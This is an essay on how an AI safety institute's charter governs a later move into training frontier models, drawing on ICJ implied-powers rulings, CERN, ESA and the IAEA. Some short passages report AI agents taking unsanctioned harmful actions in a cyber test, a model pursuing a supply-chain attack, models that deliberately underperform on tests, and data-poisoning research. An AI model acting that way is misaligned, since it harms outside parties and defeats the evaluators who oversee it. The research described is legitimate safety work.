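# How an AI safety institute's charter decides whether it can later develop AI

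## What AI safety institutes do and what a move into development would require

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Companies build these models, and governments founded the institutes to have their own staff who could evaluate the models. An institute's charter has a good deal of influence on whether it may later move into development, which here means training new models at or near the frontier. A charter is a body's founding text, which can be a treaty, a statute, a regulation, articles of association, or sometimes just a minister's decision.

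### The institutes at the end of 2026

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. Japan, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office followed in early 2024. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), wrote that the new bodies shared three functions: technical research, testing models with companies before release, and guidance for government and industry. CSIS considered it unusual for a single government body to do all three. Several institutes have since changed their names, and governments are still planning new institutes. In September 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed a national institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

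Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to an international network of institutes that began in 2024. Its members compare methods and sometimes test together. In one joint test they examined AI agents, which are programs that plan and use tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, which it wrote for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the contents. But the members are still part of their own governments. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American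 centre, CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science ministry, is an example of a well-funded institute. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has served as interim director. The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute's account of its own work includes testing, research, grants and advice to governments, but not training frontier models.

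### From testing to release

There are several steps between what the institutes do now and full development. An institute can test other people's models, modify them for research, train small models of its own, train a frontier model, and finally release one.

Testing depends above all on access to models, which the British institute gets before release because companies agree to provide them. Testing also requires staff who can design tests and interpret the results, and more compute (the processors and data centres that run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform) than one might expect. The British institute's researchers found that standard tests cap the compute an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the capability measured. The institute warned that the most informative tests "may be expensive" in a briefing that MLex covered in *AI cyber risks may be understated by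 lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some test data are themselves dangerous. The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible, but would still withhold data sets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

Testing also exposes an institute to liability, because the institute can do harm with another developer's model even if it has never trained one. During a routine cyber test in 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and the work still to be done.

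Modifying a model usually requires its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has a copy can run it. Some developers publish their weights, but for other models an institute needs the developer's help. Fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples, takes some engineering skill and modest compute. The British institute has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. Such a game needs models in which somebody has planted a hidden flaw. Fine-tuning can also undo protections. In October 2026 the institute reported on protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A team that runs such experiments may end up with a more dangerous model than it started with, which it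 then has to guard and cannot simply publish. The team also has a weaker case for holding the original developer responsible for any resulting damage.

Training a small model from scratch lets researchers answer questions that they cannot answer by studying a finished one. To learn how a body of data affects a model, they train one model with it and another without it, and compare the two. Such comparisons matter in research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves on cue. The British institute has worked on this subject with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. An institute at this level needs data that it has the legal right to use and engineers who can run training. Public research computers are probably enough. Small general-purpose models are weak, so secrecy matters less than it does for a modified frontier model,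 but a small model that specialises in biology may be harmful.

A frontier model is a much larger undertaking. The institute would need exclusive use of a very large cluster of processors for weeks or months, and probably several times the British institute's technical staff, recruited in competition with companies that pay more. It would need vast amounts of text and code, along with exercises and human judgements for the later stages of training. Both states and criminals would have reason to steal its weights and training methods. The institute would also become a developer under the law. The EU's AI Act, an example CSIS discussed in 2024, puts requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A public institute that passed this threshold and put its model into use would have to meet those requirements or find an exemption.

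If an institute releases a model to users, someone has to serve it, watch for abuse, fix faults and handle personal data, and people the model harms will look to the institute for redress. If the institute publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. It could avoid most of these problems by keeping the model for research, as some founders of a joint institute might want. But a model used only internally still needs protection from theft, and it can still misbehave.

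### Where safety research shades into development

The steps are less distinct in a laboratory than on paper. CSIS counted "specification" as a branch of technical safety research and defined it as "designing a model that produces desired results as intended". A charter that permits safety research in that sense arguably already permits designing models.

Open-weight models make the line even harder to draw. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models with published weights, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that fine-tunes such a model is therefore working near the frontier, at least in this field, without having paid for a large training run. Lawyers could argue either that the result is a new model or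 that it is a modified old one.

Some tests even produce an AI tool. The institute has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, to learn whether restricting access to those tools does any good. When an agent succeeds, the evaluators have a working copy of the tool on their own machines.

A charter that separates research from development by purpose would be hard to apply, because a team can train a frontier model for the sincere purpose of studying its safety. A ceiling on training compute is easier to check, but a fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. A charter could also forbid only the release of models. Outsiders can see whether an institute has released a model, but this ban would still allow the most expensive and most secret part of development.

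### Five features of a charter

Five features of a body's charter determine how far it can go along this path. The mandate clause states the body's purposes and functions, and work outside them is open to challenge. The amendment rule sets who must agree before those functions can change. The legal form, which might be an office in a ministry, a company or an international organisation, determines who can give the body new tasks and whether it can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Ownership of compute determines whether the body can start a training run without asking someone else for the machines. Rules on secrecy and security clearance (a state's formal finding that a person may see classified information) determine which staff and which member states can take part once the work becomes sensitive.

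### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Governments took up the idea of an international body in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the Finnish president's office posted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day the Dutch government published the text, by then with signatories from 21 countries, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a second text, which both states and companies signed. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

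| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | For a possible new international institution: setting standards, enabling verification, convening states when models cross capability thresholds | For governments, researchers and developers: common evaluation and risk management, accountability, incident reporting and early warning |
| States that signed | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and one more by 22 September; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
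| Companies that signed | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Notable absences | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Joint development | No mention | No mention |

The signatories to the Paris declaration changed between versions. The first version, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six states, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Both versions were open to further signatures when they first appeared. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks although his country did not sign. She also reported that CeSIA, a French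 safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Only the September signatories raised the idea of a new institution, and they asked UN members only to "explore" creating one. The Paris signatories relied on existing networks and agreed to look into whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information on incidents would help. Neither group proposed that states build models together. The closest wording is in the opening of the Paris text, where the signatories affirm a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe". That phrase is very unlikely to mean a joint laboratory, since companies that build models were among the signatories and the commitments that follow concern evaluation, accountability and reporting.

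The Paris text gives some idea of what a joint institute would take on if it ever trained frontier models. Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support evaluation by independent experts where appropriate, and to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The institute would need someone independent to evaluate its models, even if it had spent its early years evaluating other developers' models.

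Smaller groups of states are making their own arrangements. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on compute, defence, AI security and international governance, in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### First stage or replacement

States may found a joint research institute as the first stage of joint development or as a replacement for it. In the first case, they hire staff, pool compute and learn to trust one another with secrets while the institute is still only testing models, and they train models later. In the second, they learn what models can do and gain some influence over how companies make them safe, without adding another frontier developer. For the first few years, an outsider might not be able to tell which purpose the institute serves, because the same people would be running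 the same tests. The founders may also disagree about its purpose, and they can settle the question in the charter or leave it open.

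## How mandate clauses permit or forbid new work

Founders who want the charter to settle whether their institute may train models will start with the mandate clause. Unlike a state, which can open an AI laboratory without anyone's permission, an international organisation can do only what its member states have empowered it to do. Lawyers call these its attributed powers, and add implied powers, which are not written in the charter but follow from the functions that are. Arguments about new work are mostly about implied powers. An institute inside a ministry is governed by national law instead, although its officials will face much the same questions about wording.

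### Three rulings on implied powers

To decide whether an organisation may take up a new activity, a lawyer starts with the functions listed in its charter. If the activity is listed and no other article prohibits it, the organisation may go ahead. If it is not listed, the lawyer asks whether the organisation needs it to perform a listed function and whether anything in the charter excludes it. The lawyer gives the charter's words their ordinary meaning, but also considers their context, the charter's purpose and the organisation's own practice. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, developed this test in three advisory opinions and applied it much more generously in the second than in the third.

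In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation when a state was responsible for harm to one of its staff, which the UN Charter did not address. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges reasoned that the founders had given the UN organs, tasks and rights against its own members, and that it could not use these unless it was a legal person separate from them. Such a person does not have all the rights of a state. Its rights depend on its purposes and functions, "specified or implied" in its founding documents and "developed in practice". The UN could claim for its own losses, since it could hardly work if 58 foreign ministries had to act together each time. Claiming on behalf of the victim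 was harder to justify, and for this the judges relied on a power that arises "by necessary implication" because it is essential to the organisation's duties. UN staff work in dangerous places, and they would be less independent if they had to rely on their own governments for protection.

This was a fairly modest extension. The UN already sent people on missions, and the court let it protect them.

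In the second dispute, several UN members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for the forces the UN had sent to the Middle East in 1956 and the Congo in 1960. The ICJ's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) held that the cost of both operations counted as expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could divide among the members. The vote was nine to five, according to the ICJ's summary. The judges tested the spending against the UN's purposes, which they called broad but not unlimited. If an action is "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes", a much easier standard to meet than "essential", the court will presume that the organisation had the power to take it.

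The judges also considered who decides what a UN organ may do. In 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter had rejected proposals to make the court its final interpreter, so each organ must, at least in the first place, "determine its own jurisdiction". If the wrong organ authorises an expense, the organisation may still have to pay it. If an AI institute followed the same rules, the governing council that voted to train a model would also be the first to judge whether the charter allowed it. By the time an objection reached a court, if any court had jurisdiction, the institute might already have signed contracts for compute that its members had to honour. One of the judges, Sir Percy Spender, saw a danger in this because UN organs decide by majority. He did not accept that a majority could in effect amend the Charter by repeatedly exceeding it.

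The limit held in the third case. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. The court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the ICJ's press release, *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the last might seem to cover almost anything: "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". That objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

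The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* explains why the WHO's mandate did not cover its request for an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons is lawful. The WHO may study what nuclear weapons do to health and prepare to help survivors. But it would do the same work whether an attack was lawful or unlawful, so the legal question had too little connection with its functions. The WHO had argued in its request that prevention was the only real remedy and required clear law. The judges replied that it could prevent harm only by means that fell within its functions. The underlying rule, which they called the "principle of speciality", is that states give an organisation powers for particular common interests, and its powers end where those interests end. The judges also considered the other bodies in the UN system, whose responsibilities a health agency should not take over.

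Suppose an institute's charter gives it one function, to evaluate advanced AI models. Its staff could make a good case that they need to train small models, for example to plant a hidden flaw in one and learn how to recognise it. The case for training a frontier model is much weaker. The existing institutes evaluate frontier models without training any, which makes it hard to call training essential. The reasoning in the WHO case also counts against it, since the evaluators would run the same tests whoever had built the model. Supporters of training would do better to rely on the 1962 opinion. They could argue that training a model is appropriate to the institute's purpose because researchers learn more from a model when they have seen all of its training data and every stage of its training. An implied power can also grow when circumstances change. The argument for training would become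 stronger if companies stopped giving institutes access to their models, although evaluators could still test open-weight models, which in some fields are only months behind.

### Four kinds of clause

Founders can make these arguments easier or harder by the way they draft. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Kind of clause | Possible wording for a safety institute | Effect on a decision to train a frontier model |
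|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "The Institute shall confine itself to testing AI models and publishing the results." | Members must amend the charter first. Small training runs might pass as part of testing. |
| General purpose | "The Institute shall promote the safety of advanced AI." | The council can probably approve it. Objectors have to show that it does not serve safety. |
| List with an enabling clause | "The Institute shall test AI models and perform such other tasks as the Council decides." | The council can approve it by the majority that the clause sets, if the task fits the institute's purpose. |
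| Express prohibition | "The Institute shall not train frontier models." | The institute may not do it unless members amend the charter or agree on a narrower meaning of "train" or "frontier". |

If a charter states its purpose in general terms, whether it permits building a frontier model depends largely on what people believe about AI. Some would argue that a public frontier model is the best way to learn how to make such models safe. Others would answer that another frontier developer makes the world less safe, so the project would defeat the charter's purpose. A court that followed the 1962 opinion would be reluctant to choose between these views and would tend to let the council's decision stand.

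Enabling clauses, which let a body take on further functions without amending its charter, vary considerably in strength. The WHO's catch-all clause refers back to the organisation's objective and provides no procedure for adding a function, so the judges could ask whether any new activity was really connected with health. A clause that lets a council add tasks by a stated majority gives objectors fewer grounds to object, because the members agreed in advance on how to decide. Members of the OEEC, the post-war body for European economic cooperation, used its enabling clause for new projects. A body can also take on new functions without an enabling clause, as the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, did while its list of functions stayed the same.

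### CERN's list of machines

Most charters combine several of these devices. The charter of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a closed list, a procedure for adding to it and a prohibition, all in one article.

CERN's founders signed its convention on 1 July 1953. The original Article II, as printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), required CERN to "confine its activities" to those it listed. The basic programme was to build and run one laboratory with two accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and a synchro-cyclotron of about 0.6 GeV. CERN could also organise cooperation in nuclear research outside the laboratory. It was to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it had to make its results public.

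This mandate looks almost completely closed, but the article also provided for supplementary programmes. The Council, where each member state has one vote, could approve these by two-thirds of all members. The founders did not specify what a supplementary programme might contain, so presumably it could be anything within nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". A state could refuse to pay for a programme it disliked, but it then had no right to take part and no vote on the programme's activities, with a narrow exception for facilities it had already helped to pay for. Amending the convention required written acceptance from every member.

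CERN could build a larger machine on the same site without amending its convention. In 1965 its Council approved the intersecting storage rings, in which two beams of protons collide, as an addition to the existing synchrotron. A second laboratory required an amendment because the convention provided for "an International Laboratory" in the singular. The Council recommended amendments to the member states in December 1967, and these entered into force on 17 January 1971.

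CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended, now lets CERN build "one or more" laboratories, each with "one or more particle accelerators". It still names particular projects, including a laboratory with a synchrotron of about 300 GeV, but it also allows "any other programme" within the organisation's general field. The 300 GeV laboratory and any programme added under that phrase each need the approval of two-thirds of all members. The Council must define each programme it approves, including its administrative and financial terms, and any change to that definition needs two-thirds again. Under this text the Large Hadron Collider, far more powerful than any machine the founders had named, required a Council vote but no new treaty. CERN ended up building the 300 GeV machine next to the old site, so the legal work for a separate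 laboratory was less necessary than it had seemed in 1967.

Founders of a safety institute could copy several parts of CERN's arrangement. A council that approved a training run would have to define its size and budget, and vote again before anyone enlarged it. States that opposed the run could decline to take part or pay for it. But CERN is a rather weak precedent for a change of function. It built accelerators from the start, and its members later let it build bigger ones. They never had to decide whether to allow a different kind of work, as an institute's members would if it moved from testing models to training them.

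### How members reread a prohibition

The 1971 amendment left CERN's ban on military work unchanged. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a restriction that has proved less durable. Under Article II of its 1975 convention, members cooperate in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes".

In 2002 ESA's director general, Antonio Rodotà, said that the convention ruled out any military activity. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, held that the Cold War meaning of its phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes" was out of date and that the phrase now meant "non-aggressive". Finabel (2024), an organisation of European land forces, quotes both men. ESA adopted Poncelet's reading in 2003, according to *R&D, Capability Development, Capacity-building* (Mazurelle, 2024), a presentation by one of the agency's security strategists. ESA's work changed more slowly. Johann-Dietrich Wörner, who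 led ESA from 2015 to 2021, told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence is peaceful, but that the member states had "a rather radical interpretation" of the phrase. For that reason ESA was not working on any military project, the Jersey Evening Post reported.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed what the members wanted. In November 2022 their ministers affirmed ESA's part in providing "security-relevant benefits". In June 2025 its Council passed an enabling resolution for a new optional programme, European Resilience from Space, which would begin with frequent, detailed satellite images for security use (ESA, 2025). Before the ministers met to fund it, the director general, Josef Aschbacher, said that the convention did not need to change. He said the best proof that governments accepted the new reading was that they had asked him to propose a programme. His remarks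 appear in *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, a news report that the campaign group Space4Peace reposted.

In Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, the ministers adopted a resolution that ESA's framework is suitable for developing space technology "for security and defence", according to the text ESA showed to the press. The wording of Article II has not changed, but ESA (2025) described a "clear mandate" for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change. The ministers approved €1.35 billion over three years, the first ESA money for an initiative that supports defence programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025).

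The journalist Andrew Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, asked ESA how it reconciled the two. ESA replied that it and its members had "consistently" taken the phrase to prohibit only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace. That is hard to reconcile with what Rodotà and Wörner said while they were running the agency. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, still thought ESA's broad reading legitimate, because member states vote on its programmes and have shown by their votes that they accept it. Her argument fits the 1949 opinion, in which the court let practice help to define an organisation's functions. But Persoz (2023), writing about space law in general, argued that the "non-aggressive" reading empties the peaceful-purposes principle by merging it with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. If every state must already refrain from aggression, it is unclear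 what ESA's founders added by writing "exclusively peaceful".

ESA's new reading rests on its members' agreement, whereas several states disputed the WHO's request before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which declined it. Parties who rely on a prohibition in an AI institute's charter should therefore ask who could enforce it if most members changed their minds. Under Article XI of CERN's convention, a dispute between members over the convention's interpretation goes to the ICJ if the Council cannot settle it and the parties have not agreed on another method. Without such an article in a safety institute's charter, an outvoted member could do little except protest or withdraw.

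Wording probably matters too. Whether an activity is "peaceful" is a judgement that people can revise, whereas "work for military requirements" describes an activity by whom it serves, which is harder to reinterpret. But CERN's wording may also have lasted because its members had little use for a particle accelerator in defence, while ESA's members badly wanted satellites. "Frontier" in a ban on frontier models is closer to "peaceful", because a council could decide that a model slightly behind the best commercial ones is not a frontier model, and train it.

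In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a narrow mandate to assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. The panel can cover only non-military matters, and its reports must be non-prescriptive, meaning they can present evidence to governments but not tell them what to do. Training a model would fall outside this mandate even without an express ban, because the panel's job is to assess other people's work. The military exclusion may cause more trouble in practice, because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both hospitals and armies, and the panel will have to decide how much it can write about such a model. A majority of the General Assembly could widen the mandate by passing another resolution.

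### Whether open-ended mandates lead to more work

CERN and ESA are only two organisations, and other examples could be chosen to support almost any conclusion. The best-known comparison of many organisations is *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks. They followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and recorded which of 25 policy areas each one worked in. They also examined how open-ended each founding contract was, meaning how far it committed the founders to a broad shared project instead of a specific task. Organisations with open-ended contracts tended to add policy areas over the years, while those founded for a specific task tended to keep to it.

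This supports the intuition that a loose mandate makes growth easier, but it does not show that the wording causes the growth. States write open-ended contracts when they already trust one another and expect to do more together, and they might have expanded their cooperation under a tighter text too. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks themselves link open-ended contracts to a sense of community among members. Founders who copied the wording but lacked the trust might get much less growth than the averages suggest.

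Their measure is also poorly suited to this question. An institute that went from testing models to training them would probably remain in the same policy area (technology or research) and so count as unchanged. The measure would also have missed CERN's move to far larger machines. The study does give reason to doubt that governments that work together closely will leave a broad purpose clause unused for long.

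### A sample clause

A single sentence for a safety institute is enough to show how much can depend on a few words:

> The Institute shall evaluate advanced AI models, conduct research on their safety, and develop methods and tools for these purposes, including AI models.

If the sentence ended after "evaluate advanced AI models", the institute could run other developers' models, probe them and probably fine-tune them for a test. Training a frontier model would need an implied power, which the 1996 opinion makes difficult to establish.

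A mandate for "research" permits much more. It would cover small training runs and, under CSIS's broad definition of safety research, perhaps even the development of a frontier model. However, a cautious lawyer would advise against spending several hundred million euros on the basis of that broad definition.

The effect of "develop" in a mandate clause depends on its object. An institute that develops "methods and tools" writes testing software, whereas one that develops "advanced AI" is a laboratory. The object matters more than the verb here, but founders sometimes argue at length over a verb and then accept a vague noun.

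The last three words, "including AI models", make a model count as a tool, because lawyers usually take "including" to introduce examples of a category. Without those words, the institute could still argue that a model is a kind of tool, but its opponents could argue that nobody in the negotiations had meant that. With them, the institute may train models of any size, restrained only by the phrase "for these purposes". That phrase would stop it from building a commercial product, but not from training a frontier model to study it.

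Founders who want to rule out frontier development could replace the last three words with a separate sentence: "The Institute shall not train any model using more than 10^25 operations." A number is harder to reinterpret than "frontier", but the founders would have to decide whose operations count. If only the institute's own operations count, it could still fine-tune a strong open-weight model, because fine-tuning uses few operations compared with the original training. Counting the original developer's operations too would prevent this, but it would also stop the institute from modifying the strongest open models for safety tests, which even many opponents of public development would want it to do.

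Founders who want the institute to be able to develop AI later could follow CERN and write "including any AI model whose training the Council approves by two-thirds of all Member States". They might also require the Council to define each training run before it starts, and excuse members who vote against a run from paying for it. Such a clause would clearly empower the institute to train models and give doubtful governments a vote on each run.

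If the two groups cannot agree, the most likely compromise is to write only "develop methods and tools," which both could sign. The first council with enough money for a large training run would then have to decide what the founders meant.

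## How the IAEA took on new functions without amending its list of functions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked under a broadly written charter for almost seventy years. Its founders approved the charter's list of functions in October 1956, and its members have never amended that list. Yet the agency has barely performed some of those functions, and it runs a programme that the list does not mention.

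### What the statute allows

Article III of the IAEA's statute authorises the agency to assist research, supply materials and equipment, spread information, train scientists, apply safeguards, set safety standards and acquire facilities. Safeguards are checks, mostly accounting and inspections, that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The first item is by far the widest, because it lets the agency carry out "any operation or service useful in" researching, developing or applying atomic energy for peaceful purposes. "Useful" is about as easy to satisfy as "appropriate", the test in the 1962 opinion on the UN's expenses. Read literally, the clause would let the agency design and run a power reactor.

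The founders also gave the agency the means to carry out its functions. Under Article IX, members can give the agency uranium and plutonium, which it may keep in its own depots. It must protect this material against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and spread it around the world so that no region holds a large amount. Article VII counts guards as staff. The agency may build or acquire any plant useful for its functions, provided that the facilities otherwise available to it in the area are inadequate or offered on unsatisfactory terms. The Board of Governors, on which 35 states now sit, takes most decisions by a simple majority.

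Other articles set the limits. The agency must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. It can apply safeguards and safety standards to a state's own programme only if the state asks or has accepted the agency's help. Under Article XIV, the Board divides administrative expenses, including most safeguards costs, among all the members, but the agency is supposed to pay for materials and plant out of charges to users and voluntary gifts. A majority could therefore approve a reactor but could not make every member help pay for it.

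Members have amended the statute three times, with effect from 31 January 1963, 1 June 1973 and 28 December 1989, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page. All three amendments concern Article VI, which covers the make-up of the Board. A further amendment to that article, from 1999, is still not in force. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the dispute over Board seats to the drafting of the statute, when Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

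Members amended Article VI but left the functions alone because nobody can interpret a board of 25 seats as a board of 34. Members who want new work done, however, can usually find words in Article III to cover it. The agency interprets those words generously. The IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* describes the statute, "whether express or implied", as the basis for everything the agency does.

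### A supplier without customers

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 as a kind of bank for nuclear material. The nuclear powers would contribute material from their stockpiles, and the agency would guard it and allocate it to peaceful uses. In *Looking back*, David Fischer counts four main tasks in Eisenhower's plan and finds that none was likely to be carried out soon when the agency opened in 1957. Fischer had helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there until the early 1980s.

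The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, almost none of it reached Vienna, so the agency built no store and recruited no guards. Uranium turned out to be plentiful and nuclear power developed slowly. Countries that did want a reactor found it quicker to deal directly with the supplier. The United States, the agency's main patron, also preferred direct sales, partly because it could then choose its customers.

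The agency turned to technical assistance for poorer countries and to radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of elements used in medicine, farming and engineering. Fischer points out that the statute mentions neither, although its clause on useful services easily covers both. In 1958 the agency's General Conference, where every member has a vote, decided over strong Soviet opposition to build a laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and the United States gave $600,000 for it. From 1961 the laboratory measured fallout, calibrated instruments and analysed samples for the safety and safeguards staff. The United States had also offered a small reactor, which the agency did not take up.

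The power to hold nuclear material stayed in the statute, so members could use it half a century later without an amendment. Some governments feared that countries new to nuclear power would build their own enrichment plants, which can also produce material for bombs, unless they could rely on outside fuel. In 2010 the Board approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which suits power reactors but not weapons. Donors paid for it, starting with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and the first uranium arrived at a store in eastern Kazakhstan in October 2019. The agency owns the uranium and can sell it to a member whose supply has failed for political reasons. The reserve holds roughly enough to fill one large reactor, which makes it much smaller than the bank Eisenhower proposed.

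Opponents of public AI development could fairly conclude that a power can still be used after decades of disuse, and that a clause on training models would remain a risk for as long as it stayed in the charter. Supporters should probably expect less from such a clause, because the IAEA's founders described a nuclear fuel bank in detail, down to the guards, and it still took 62 years and a new political reason for the agency to get one.

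### Safeguards and outside treaties

The safeguards clause has two parts. One covers materials and equipment that the agency supplies, and the agency has never supplied much. The other allows safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", and most of the later growth in safeguards came through it. States could agree on a new treaty and name the agency as inspector without amending the statute.

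The agency's safeguards work started slowly. Fischer writes that the first Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit any safeguards staff. In 1959 it approved the first safeguards, on three tons of uranium that Canada had sent to Japan, and in 1961 it adopted rules that covered only smaller research reactors. From 1963, the American and Soviet governments began to agree that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Latin American states accepted agency safeguards in the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work.

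The safeguards budget rose from $1.3 million in 1970 to $4.8 million in 1975, and spending reached $86 million in 1996, according to Fischer. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, gives €135 million for 2017 in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (2017). These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but the growth is large either way. Hibbs thinks the treaty obligation made states more willing to pay for safeguards through the regular budget. Poorer members accepted larger safeguards budgets on the understanding that money for technical cooperation would also grow, and that fund rose from about $5 million in 1970 to €90 million in 2017.

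In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running a secret weapons programme, which showed that checking only the material a state declared was not enough. The agency's staff proposed stronger measures, which some Western governments resisted as too intrusive. In 1997 the Board approved a model "additional protocol", under which a state gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. Only states that conclude such a protocol are bound by it. Once again the agency's rights grew through separate agreements, without a change to Article III.

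States have also passed over the IAEA when it seemed the obvious choice. In 1958, when governments were discussing how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, it was the only global atomic authority. The Western powers insisted that it deal only with peaceful activities, and they did not consider checking for weapons tests a peaceful activity. When negotiators completed a test ban treaty in 1996, they gave verification to a new organisation. Governments that wanted to build AI together might likewise prefer a new body, even if an existing institute's charter allowed it to do the work.

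### Safety rules that stayed voluntary

The founders had also expected safety rules to become binding, because the agency would supply materials for projects all over the world. Each project agreement would require the state to follow the agency's safety measures, and inspectors would check that it did. But the agency supplied so little that the rules bound hardly any states.

In 1960 the Board allowed at most two safety inspections a year of any operation the agency had assisted. The agency never formally appointed a safety inspector, although other staff seem to have made a few visits in the early 1960s. In 1976 the Board replaced routine inspections with advisory missions, which needed the state's agreement. Members can evidently let a function shrink, as well as grow, without an amendment.

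Attempts to make the standards themselves binding also failed. In 1974 the agency began a large set of codes and guides for nuclear power plants. The Board decided that they should be recommendations, and members rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. The experts who began drafting a safety convention in 1992 left the codes out because they feared locking in standards that would need frequent changes. Hibbs reports another objection, that an international regulator might blur the responsibility of the state where a plant stands. These arguments are reasonable, and the voluntary codes had some use. In 1987, 47 states answered a questionnaire about their regulators, and the replies generally matched the agency's recommendations.

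Safety work grew mainly after accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, proposed two conventions, one requiring states to report accidents promptly and one on how states would help each other afterwards. The Board thought guidelines would be enough. It agreed to expand the safety programme that year only if voluntary contributions covered the cost.

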